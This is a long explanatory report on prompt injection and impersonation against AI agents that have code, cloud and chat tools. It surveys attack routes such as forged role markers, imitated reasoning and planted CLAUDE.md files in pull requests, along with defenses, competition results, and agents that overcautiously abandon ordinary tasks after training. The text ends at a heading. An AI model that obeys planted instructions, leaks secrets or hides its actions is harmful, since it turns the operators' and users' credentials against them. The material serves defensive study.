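# Prompt injection and impersonation against AI assistants with access to code, cloud systems and messaging

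## How an assistant with tools takes in text and acts on it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to give them. When this software could only reply with text, a successful attack did little more than produce a rude or false answer. Companies have since connected models to tools. An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model that other software runs in a loop with tools, so its output can also change code, run commands on cloud servers and send mail. An attacker who can steer the output can therefore cause any of these actions.

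An assistant should take instructions only from its principals: the company that developed the model, the operator who configures and deploys the assistant, and the user who gives it tasks. Everyone else whose text reaches it is a third party. A stranger's bug report, for example, may inform the assistant's work but should not direct it. A trust boundary separates text that may direct the assistant from text that may only inform it. Most of the security problems arise because language models don't reliably keep the two separate.

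### The loop

A software team might have an assistant that can write to its repository, the shared store of its source code. The repository is public, so strangers can file bug reports ("issues") and propose changes ("pull requests"). The assistant also has a credential (a secret that lets its holder act on a system) for a role in the team's cloud account, which lets it deploy new versions of the team's service. It reads and posts in the team chat, where people give it work. An engineer writes in the chat that last night's deployment failed and asks the assistant to find out why and fix it.

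What happens next follows the pattern that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lays out for OpenAI's coding assistant Codex:

1. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, assembles a prompt. Standing instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the available tools come first, then the engineer's message.
2. Software turns the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces further tokens from them.
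3. The new tokens form either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here the model requests the deployment log.
4. The harness carries out the call and appends the log to the prompt.
5. The model runs again on the longer prompt. The log points to a configuration file, so the next call fetches that file; a comment in the file points to an issue, so the next call fetches the issue. Then come an edit, a deployment and a message in the chat. The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call in it.

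According to Bolin, a single request to the assistant can set off hundreds of such calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the model only requests an operation, and other software runs it and returns the result to the conversation. Safety therefore depends on which requests the harness will carry out and on what influences the model to make them.

The whole prompt shapes the assistant's choices, and its text comes from several sources. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a message about file and network permissions, any extra instructions from a configuration file, further instructions gathered from several sources, and a note on the working directory. Some tool descriptions come from outside servers that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools into assistants. Each new prompt begins with the full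 text of the previous one, so a line from the deployment log remains in the prompt for every later choice, at least until the harness compresses a conversation that has grown too long.

Messages carry role labels, which Bolin lists in descending order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. These labels do not enforce a trust boundary because they are part of the same text as the messages. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Anthropic's interface returns tool results in a marked block inside a message with the user role, so a stranger's issue and the engineer's request both arrive under that role. Developers train models to rank some roles above others, which changes what a model is likely to do but does not make any behavior impossible.

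### Who can put text in front of it

The engineer who asked for the fix is one author among many. In the course of an ordinary week the team assistant's prompt can hold text from all of these:

| What the assistant reads | Who can write there |
|---|---|
| System prompt and configuration files | The operator, and anyone able to change those files |
| Team chat | Colleagues, guests in a shared channel, other bots, whoever has taken over a colleague's account |
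| Issues, pull requests and comments | On a public repository, practically anyone |
| Source code and package documentation | The team, and the maintainers of every package it imports |
| Cloud logs and error messages | The team's own services, and anyone who sends them a request that ends up in a log |
| Web pages | Whoever runs the site or can post on it |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool |
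| Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant itself, drawing on any of the above |

Only the operator and the colleagues have any business giving orders. The other authors can still write sentences in the imperative.

### Injection and impersonation

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) classifies prompt injection by how the attacker's instructions reach the model. In a direct injection, the attacker gives them straight to the model, for example in a user message. A colleague might do this by trying to talk the team assistant out of the operator's ban on Friday deployments. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instructions in content that enters the prompt later, such as a web page, an email or a tool's response. For example, a stranger might file an issue containing a paragraph addressed to the assistant, which reads it when someone on the team asks it to go through the open issues.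 Both kinds of injection can affect the assistant's reply, as well as which tool it chooses, what arguments it passes and how it interprets earlier results.

Impersonation means making the assistant treat a sender, or a piece of text, as having more authority than its real source has. Unlike injection, it relies on who the text seems to come from rather than what the text says. For example, a guest in the chat might copy the name and picture of the head of engineering and ask for a routine deployment. Nothing is wrong with the wording, and the assistant would be right to comply if the head of engineering had sent the request.

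The difference matters because a check that catches one can miss the other. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a customer-service assistant with orders to keep its pricing method secret. A logged-in customer tells it to set those orders aside and explain the method. The customer is who the system takes them to be, so a check of the source passes and the attack goes ahead. In the team chat, verifying the sender would expose the false head of engineering but not the planted issue, because the engineer really did ask the assistant to read it.

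In practice, attackers combine prompt injection with impersonation. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of tests for injection in long documents, includes an attack called authority spoofing. In one scenario, a model reviews papers for a conference, and one paper contains planted text calling for the paper to be accepted, written as if it came from the organisers.

Models may distinguish between roles even less clearly in their internal activations. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations which role it was assigning to a piece of text. The training data was identical passages under different role labels, so that only the label differed. They then took text in the style of a model's own reasoning and labelled it as user input. The style overrode the label in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI,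 where the classifier rated the text 85% reasoning and 2% user.

The models' behaviour showed the same confusion. Across six OpenAI models, including the GPT-5 family, attacks that imitated the model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers reworded the same arguments to remove the imitated style, success fell to 10%. In a separate run of 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out private data, success rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. If Ye and colleagues are right, a successful injection is a kind of impersonation, because the planted text works by sounding like somebody the model should obey.

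### What Greshake and others showed in 2023

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, but in the indirect form the attacker puts instructions in text that the assistant will read. According to the paper, an attacker can leave this text where a search will retrieve it, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it. The attacker can also hide the instructions, for instance in an image, or use a short first instruction to make the assistant fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

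The researchers built mock applications on GPT-4 with tools for search, email, an address book and stored notes, and planted instructions in what those tools returned. One compromised mail assistant read the user's address book and forwarded the planted message to the contacts, where other assistants might read it. Another application saved part of the attack to its notes. After a reset, the attacker regained control when the user asked the application to read those notes. On Bing Chat, a live product at the time, hidden text on a web page made the chatbot coax a user into giving their name. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it didn't block the same kind of prompt when it was in a web page.

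The paper's attack on GitHub Copilot, which at that time completed lines of code, was less successful. It worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs. These were demonstrations, and the mock applications ran on prepared content, so the paper shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. The models are also long out of date, but later assistants have the same route from a stranger's text, through a retrieval tool, to an action on the user's behalf.

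### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when given a sentence to translate, would obey an instruction inside the sentence instead, even when the surrounding prompt warned about such instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection because the programming mistake looked identical. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. A careless program builds a command by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a ready-made string. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the intended command early and add another, which might delete the table of users.

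Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username, and sends the username separately, so the database never interprets it as a command, whatever characters it contains. Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with instructions in one slot and data in another. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture of the time.

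In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by enforcing a distinction that databases already make between commands and data. Language models have no such built-in distinction. They predict the next token from all the tokens so far, so an applicant's CV enters the prediction in the same way as the recruiter's request to score it. Developers can train a model to favour instructions or mark which passages are data, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

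That "may" is worth keeping because the argument is about guarantees and provides little information about how often attacks succeed. A model could resist nearly every attempt in a test and still not offer a guarantee comparable to that of a parameterised query. David C therefore advises limiting the damage and keeping language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### The confused deputy

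He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story it calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file gave the compiler that name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

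Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious patches. Blocking the compiler from writing users' output into its own directory would also have blocked users with legitimate access to files there. Blocking only the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The underlying fault was that the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file.

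The team assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Its operator gave it the cloud role, and the engineer gave it a task. The stranger's issue has no authority, but it only has to influence which tool call the model emits. The call then goes out with the team's credential, which the cloud provider accepts as valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the attacker in an indirect injection as the effective initiator of an action that carries the user's authority. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a review of 116 papers, Chu (2026) traces all the tool-layer attacks it covers to one cause, "principal trust inversion", which reads like a restatement of Hardy's diagnosis. The claim that they all share this cause deserves some caution, because one person classified all the papers.

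Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. With capabilities, a user with no right to the billing file could not have sent the compiler's output there by typing the file's name. Capabilities only partly help an assistant. The engineer wanted a deployment, so the assistant rightly had permission to deploy, and the model can still use that permission for the stranger's purpose. Some system designs try to restore the separation outside the model by preventing untrusted text from determining which actions the assistant takes.

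### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

Willison offered a simpler test in June 2025. An assistant is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, a combination he called the lethal trifecta. The team assistant meets all three conditions. Its cloud role can reach passwords and customer records, its prompt includes issues written by strangers, and it can comment on a public page. An injected instruction could have it read a secret and post it in a comment, where the attacker collects it. Security people call this exfiltration. Willison's examples included GitHub's MCP server, a single tool that could read public issues, access private repositories and publish pull requests.

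The theft appears to have become harder since mid-2025. In June 2025 Willison thought a model would very probably obey such an instruction. In August 2026 he reported, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 injection attempts, across 72 scenarios, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which automated checks replace most of the user's approvals. Willison asked for more independent confirmation, and doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package when the set-up instruction to install it looked plausible.

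The usual advice is to remove one of the three conditions, most often outward communication. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached users in June 2026, limits outbound network requests for this reason. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still enter the conversation and affect the response.

That concession is a large one for the team assistant. Even if the team blocks every channel through which data could leave, a planted instruction can still lead the assistant to delete a database, overwrite the repository's history or deploy a broken version of the service. Such an attack requires only untrusted content and a tool that can change something, so an assistant that passes the trifecta test can still be dangerous.

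Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration", and welcomed a broader rule from Meta, the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an assistant working without supervision may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The team assistant has all three even with its outward channels closed, because a deployment changes state. The rule would therefore require a person or some other reliable check to approve its work. David C describes the worst case of an injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For this team, that means access to its code and live service, and the ability to post in its chat as an assistant that colleagues are used to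 trusting.

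## How models are trained to decide whose instructions count

Developers train language models to favour text from some sources over others because they cannot give a model the separation between commands and data that a database has. The harness labels each message's role with reserved tokens, called role markers, and the model learns in training what to do when messages with different markers conflict.

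### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI adopted the approach that Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's, like an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their hierarchy gives the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and finally tool outputs.

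An instruction's rank matters only when it conflicts with another instruction. A chatbot whose system prompt tells it to sell cars should answer in Spanish if a user asks. But a user who tells it to sell a car for a dollar is working against the operator, and the chatbot should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed.

For compatible instructions, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. To get examples of indirect injection, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the first model.

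After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by up to 63% on tests of resistance to attack. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. Merely describing the hierarchy in the system prompt worked far less well. The trained model was sometimes too cautious, mainly on harmless prompts designed to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected the trained models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

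For simplicity, "The Instruction Hierarchy" treats every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore, although it acknowledges that some are useful. For example, a file in a team's repository might say to run the tests before deploying, and an engineer on the team would want the assistant to do so. An issue filed by a stranger reaches the model through the same kind of tool output, so the model can't use the message's rank to tell the two apart.

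Later work ranks instructions more finely. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises more severe violations more heavily. But any such scheme depends on text being labelled correctly. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models learn to trust the higher roles even from ordinary chat logs, where system prompts are mostly obeyed. Mislabelled text therefore gains influence it shouldn't have.

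Attackers exploit this by forging the labels. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatInject, an attack that imitates role markers inside a tool's output. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model with no added defence, ChatInject succeeded in 46% of tests, while a plain instruction to disregard earlier orders succeeded in 25%. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 30% and 8%.

### The published orders of authority

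OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the order of authority they want their models to follow. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come system-level rules, which OpenAI also sets, then the instructions of the developer who builds on the model (the operator, in the team's case), then the user's. At the bottom are guidelines, defaults that the other levels can change. Tool outputs, quoted text and attached files have no authority of their own, but someone with authority can delegate some to them. For instance, the engineer could tell the assistant to follow the deployment steps in a particular file, which resolves the difficulty about running the tests.

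Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, though this is not a strict ranking. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot direct Claude to act against users' basic interests. Claude should treat instructions inside an email, a search result or a tool's output as information, not as commands. It should also be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for Anthropic.

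Under either document, the assistant should read the stranger's issue without following instructions in it. But the documents only describe how a model should behave, and the developer still has to train it to behave that way.

### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ*, a training method from Berkeley (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), divides the input into a prompt, which the model should obey, and data, which it should only process. An ordinary program places reserved tokens between the two parts and repeatedly deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens, until none is left.

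The researchers then trained the model on a mixture of examples. Half were clean. In a quarter, they appended an instruction from some other example to the data. In the remaining quarter, they first added a fake answer and fake separators, so that the original task looked finished and a new one seemed to begin. (Examples with no data part stayed clean.) The correct answer was always the answer to the real prompt. If x is the input and y⁺ the wanted answer, training minimises

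−log p(y⁺ | x),

which is smaller the more probable the model finds the wanted answer.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that this leaves out half of the problem, because the model never learns which answer to avoid. There are so many possible answers that making one more likely does little to suppress any particular other one. SecAlign therefore trains on preference pairs. In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function, the data says that it should test whether a number is prime, and someone has appended a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The wanted answer y⁺ is the function and the unwanted answer y⁻ is a reply about dinosaurs. Since both answers already exist in the original dataset, nobody has to write or label anything. The training minimises

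−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the model favours the wanted answer over the unwanted one more than it did at the start. Comparing with π₀ also discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

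Both teams tested their models by planting an instruction to print a particular word. StruQ cut the success rate of hand-written attacks on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B to 2% or less, with almost no loss of quality in ordinary answers. It was less effective against attacks that a program optimises for each input. One such attack, which uses the model's gradients to find strings that make the attacker's answer more likely, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%. On two newer models, the strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time against SecAlign, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ.

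### Why a learned preference is not a boundary

StruQ combines an enforced rule with a learned one. The filter is an ordinary program, and no wording will get a reserved token past it. Training the model lowers the probability of the unwanted answer on the examples it covers, in the hope that the probability will also be low on inputs nobody has tried. It never reaches zero, and an attacker can search for the inputs where it is highest. The gradient attack does this without forging any reserved tokens.

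Results also depend on the test. The SecAlign experiments used single questions and no tools. He et al. attacked agents with tools, using attacks that adapted to the model's behaviour over up to 248 attempts per task. They hijacked an undefended Llama-3.1-8B in 7 of 40 tasks and a SecAlign-trained version in 5. They hijacked gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained on the instruction hierarchy, in 37 of 40. The researchers deliberately made the tests hard by picking tasks where simple attacks had already broken an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026).

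### The Gray Swan competition

The best public comparison of models comes from a competition that the security firm Gray Swan AI ran with support from AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The final analysis excludes four pilot scenarios, leaving 37.

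In each scenario, the model was partway through a task for a user, and the participant could write text in one fixed place, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. The harmful action was close to the user's task. For example, when a user asked for urgent emails, the attack had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

Attacks succeeded against every model at least some of the time, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.82% for agents using tools such as email and shopping, 3.13% for agents operating a screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. The lower coding figure is only weak evidence that coding agents are safer. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

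How a company trains its models seems to matter more for resisting attacks than how capable they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and resistance was weak and could have arisen by chance. A Meta model trained with an improved version of SecAlign was among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

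Planting text that imitated the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Fake message boundaries succeeded 4.0% of the time. Most other tactics scored only slightly lower, so the ranking is weak evidence, but it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's role by its style.

#### Attacks that the user would not notice

To succeed, most attacks had to make the model carry out the harmful action and hide it in the final reply. A program checked the action, and a second language model checked the reply. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the first and two used only the second. The reasoning for checking the reply was that users tend to read it and skip the long record of tool calls.

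This rule makes the published rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those passed the check on the reply. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A model that reports what it has done gives the user a chance to respond, but the team assistant's user might not see the report until after the database is gone.

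In other respects the rules favoured the attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause. A stranger filing an issue would know much less. Participants could also watch the response and try again. The organisers asked companies to switch off their additional filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That is reasonable for concealed attacks, but attackers who didn't care about being noticed could exceed the headline rates. The competition also excluded attacks that build up over several turns.

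#### What carries over from one model to another

The researchers next tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, while 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, the most susceptible. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

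An attack that beats the strongest model is therefore useful against almost any model, but an attacker learns little about beating a strong model by practising on a weak one. Some attacks needed very little adjustment. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Switching to another company's model may not protect against such an attack.

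### What a low rate means after many attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 139 attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹³⁹). With a thousand attempts, the chance is more than 99%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, eight attempts are enough for an even chance. A stranger can try again by filing another issue on the team's repository, which takes very little effort.

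But real attempts are not independent, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. It applies the same success rate to every scenario, although participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37. If attempts were spread evenly and the other 24 scenarios were unbreakable, the success rate in the 13 weak ones would be about 1.4%. For a scenario picked at random, 139 attempts would then give about a 30% chance of success, and no number of attempts could raise it above 35%. Resending the same failed text may also achieve little.

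Attackers can improve their odds by learning from earlier attempts. Participants watched what happened, changed their wording and reused whatever had worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who has found a working attack on Opus 4.5 therefore has far better odds than one in 200 on the next attempt. The formula shows that a small rate can still be a large risk, but it can't predict how many issues a particular attacker would need to file.

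Newer models appear to do better. The competition tested Claude models up to Opus 4.5 and GPT models up to GPT-5.1, all released in 2025. In the Trajectory Labs test that Willison reported, newer Claude models resisted all 720 attempts. If attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, 720 independent attempts would all fail by chance less than 3% of the time. At a 0.3% success rate, they would all fail about 11% of the time, so the result is compatible with a small remaining risk.

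The two tests also measured different things. Trajectory Labs attacked Claude Code with its automated checks running, while the competition's entrants attacked models with the companies' filters off. Trajectory Labs also averaged ten attempts per scenario, far fewer than a crowd competing for prizes would make. The improvement may come from the models, the checks or the milder attack, and the total of zero doesn't show how much each contributed.

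### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers train models on the attacks they discover. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a safer model. They ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. PISmith also collected slightly more against Llama-3.1-8B.

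The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested the trained models on the 40 weak-spot tasks with three attacks not used in training. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three. The last column covers a third collection, which the researchers gathered with their own tool, PIPETTE.

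| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. These comparisons were with agents trained on fewer attacks, not with untrained agents, though news coverage summed up the result as more training making agents easier to hijack. Two of the three differences amount to only one or two tasks. PIPETTE's collection was the largest, at 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence every time. The experiment is therefore evidence that the number of attacks alone is a poor guide to how well a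 collection works, but not that a large collection does harm.

He and colleagues think the variety of attacks explains the difference. An automated attacker that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both older tools encourage varied wording, but RL-Hammer could achieve this by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

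PIPETTE instead uses a language model to describe how each successful attack works, and builds a catalogue of these strategies. The attacking model gets a higher reward when a successful attack uses a strategy the catalogue doesn't cover. By the researchers' own measure, PIPETTE's catalogue covered unseen attacks much better than the older tools' collections did. Greater variety probably explains the difference, but this isn't established, because the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled tasks.

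An assistant with a low hijack rate may also be less useful. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15% afterward. An agent that gives up whenever a document contains something phrased as a command is hard to hijack, but it would also fail to fix the team's deployment.

PIPETTE's own training method tries to avoid this by rewarding the model for checking whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also compares how likely each token would be if the model were told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the model were told to follow it, and favours tokens that are more likely in the first case. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way completed 41% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B's completion rate rose from 62% to 65%. On gpt-oss-20b, the method cut successful hijacks by the strongest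 adaptive attack from 37 of the 40 tasks to 4.

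## Build pipelines that let outsiders' issues and pull requests reach an agent

In most of the attacks described so far, someone asked the assistant to read the text that hijacked it. In a build pipeline, an agent can read such text without anyone asking it to. Software teams use CI/CD pipelines to build, test and release software automatically when a repository changes, and some have added agents that review proposed changes or sort incoming bug reports. Such an agent can start work as soon as a stranger submits a change or report, with access to the repository's credentials.

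### From a stranger's submission to a posted result

On GitHub, pipelines usually run on the site's own automation service, GitHub Actions. A team writes a workflow, a file that names an event and lists the steps to run when it happens. With an agent that reviews pull requests, the chain looks like this:

1. An outsider copies the repository into their own account (a "fork"), changes some files and opens a pull request.
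2. GitHub starts a temporary machine called a runner. A step called the checkout downloads the project onto it, including the outsider's changes.
3. The workflow inserts the title and description of the pull request into a prompt and starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the prompt and the files. The runner also holds a temporary credential for the repository, the GITHUB_TOKEN, and usually the key that pays for the model.
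5. The agent posts its review as a comment. Some workflows also let it run commands or push code.

The public comment can also carry stolen data, so all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta are present before anyone on the team looks at the pull request.

When a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the ordinary trigger, GitHub prevents the workflow from reading the repository's stored secrets. The pull_request_target trigger makes those secrets available, and a team that wants an agent to review every outside contribution has a reason to choose it. A workflow that starts when someone opens an issue also lacks this protection, because an issue involves no fork.

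*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found about 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's. Those counts include workflows that strangers cannot start, so fewer repositories are exposed, but nobody seems to know how many.

### Text in a pull request and files in its branch

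An outsider's instructions can reach the agent in two ways. The more obvious is through the text of an issue or pull request, which the workflow pastes into the user's message in the prompt. Developers have trained models to be wary of instructions in that text.

The other way is through a configuration file. Coding agents look in a project for a file of standing instructions: CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's and GEMINI.md for Google's. Teams use these files to record their conventions, and Anthropic's workflow tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. If an outsider adds such a file to a pull request, the checkout puts it on the runner, and the agent loads it as the operator's instructions before reviewing the outsider's code.

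This is a form of impersonation in which the attacker doesn't have to imitate anyone, because the harness gives the file the operator's authority. A model's training in the instruction hierarchy therefore helps the attacker.

To measure the difference, Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows on GitHub. For each run, their software created a new repository, installed the workflow, submitted the attack, waited for the result and deleted the repository. It then judged most attacks by their effects, such as whether a token had appeared in a comment. Attacks meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw leave no such trace, so a language model judged those reviews and the researchers checked every verdict.

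The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, covering agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of an open-source coding assistant. They ran each attack five times on each model they tested it on. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow they tested, 15 worked against at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack they rated as high severity.

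The next table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding two tests on Cline's agent and an attack that only runs up costs.

| Model | Through issue or pull request text | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
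| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The researchers also tested identical instructions in pull request descriptions and in configuration files. An instruction to recover the project's Google API key failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the description, but succeeded in all five on each when it was in GEMINI.md. Seven models were vulnerable to at least one configuration-file attack, and in 10 of the 14 comparisons on those models, the attack succeeded through the file but failed through the description.

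Training still matters, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both. Two such attacks per model are too few to tell whether newer models are getting better at resisting them. To resist, a model also has to judge the file by what it asks for, because the harness presents an attacker's file the same way as the team's own.

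Every attack on GitHub either worked in all five runs on a given model or failed in all five. With only five runs, though, an attack that always failed could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that always worked could have a rate as low as 57%. To check whether exact wording mattered, the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the paraphrases in the configuration file worked, and none of those in the description did.

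Two of the attacks also worked through a configuration file on GitLab and Hugging Face, in workflows the researchers wrote themselves. One of the two, a token theft, also succeeded from the description on Hugging Face in all five runs. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the user's text from the operator's, but they did not test this.

The researchers made the attack easier by changing the trigger in Google's workflow from the ordinary one it ships with to pull_request_target, which Google documents with a security warning. The theft of the Google key depends on that change. The ordinary trigger should also keep a stranger's fork from using the key that an agent needs to call its model, so a repository with default settings is probably harder to attack than these results suggest.

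### What the hijacked agents did

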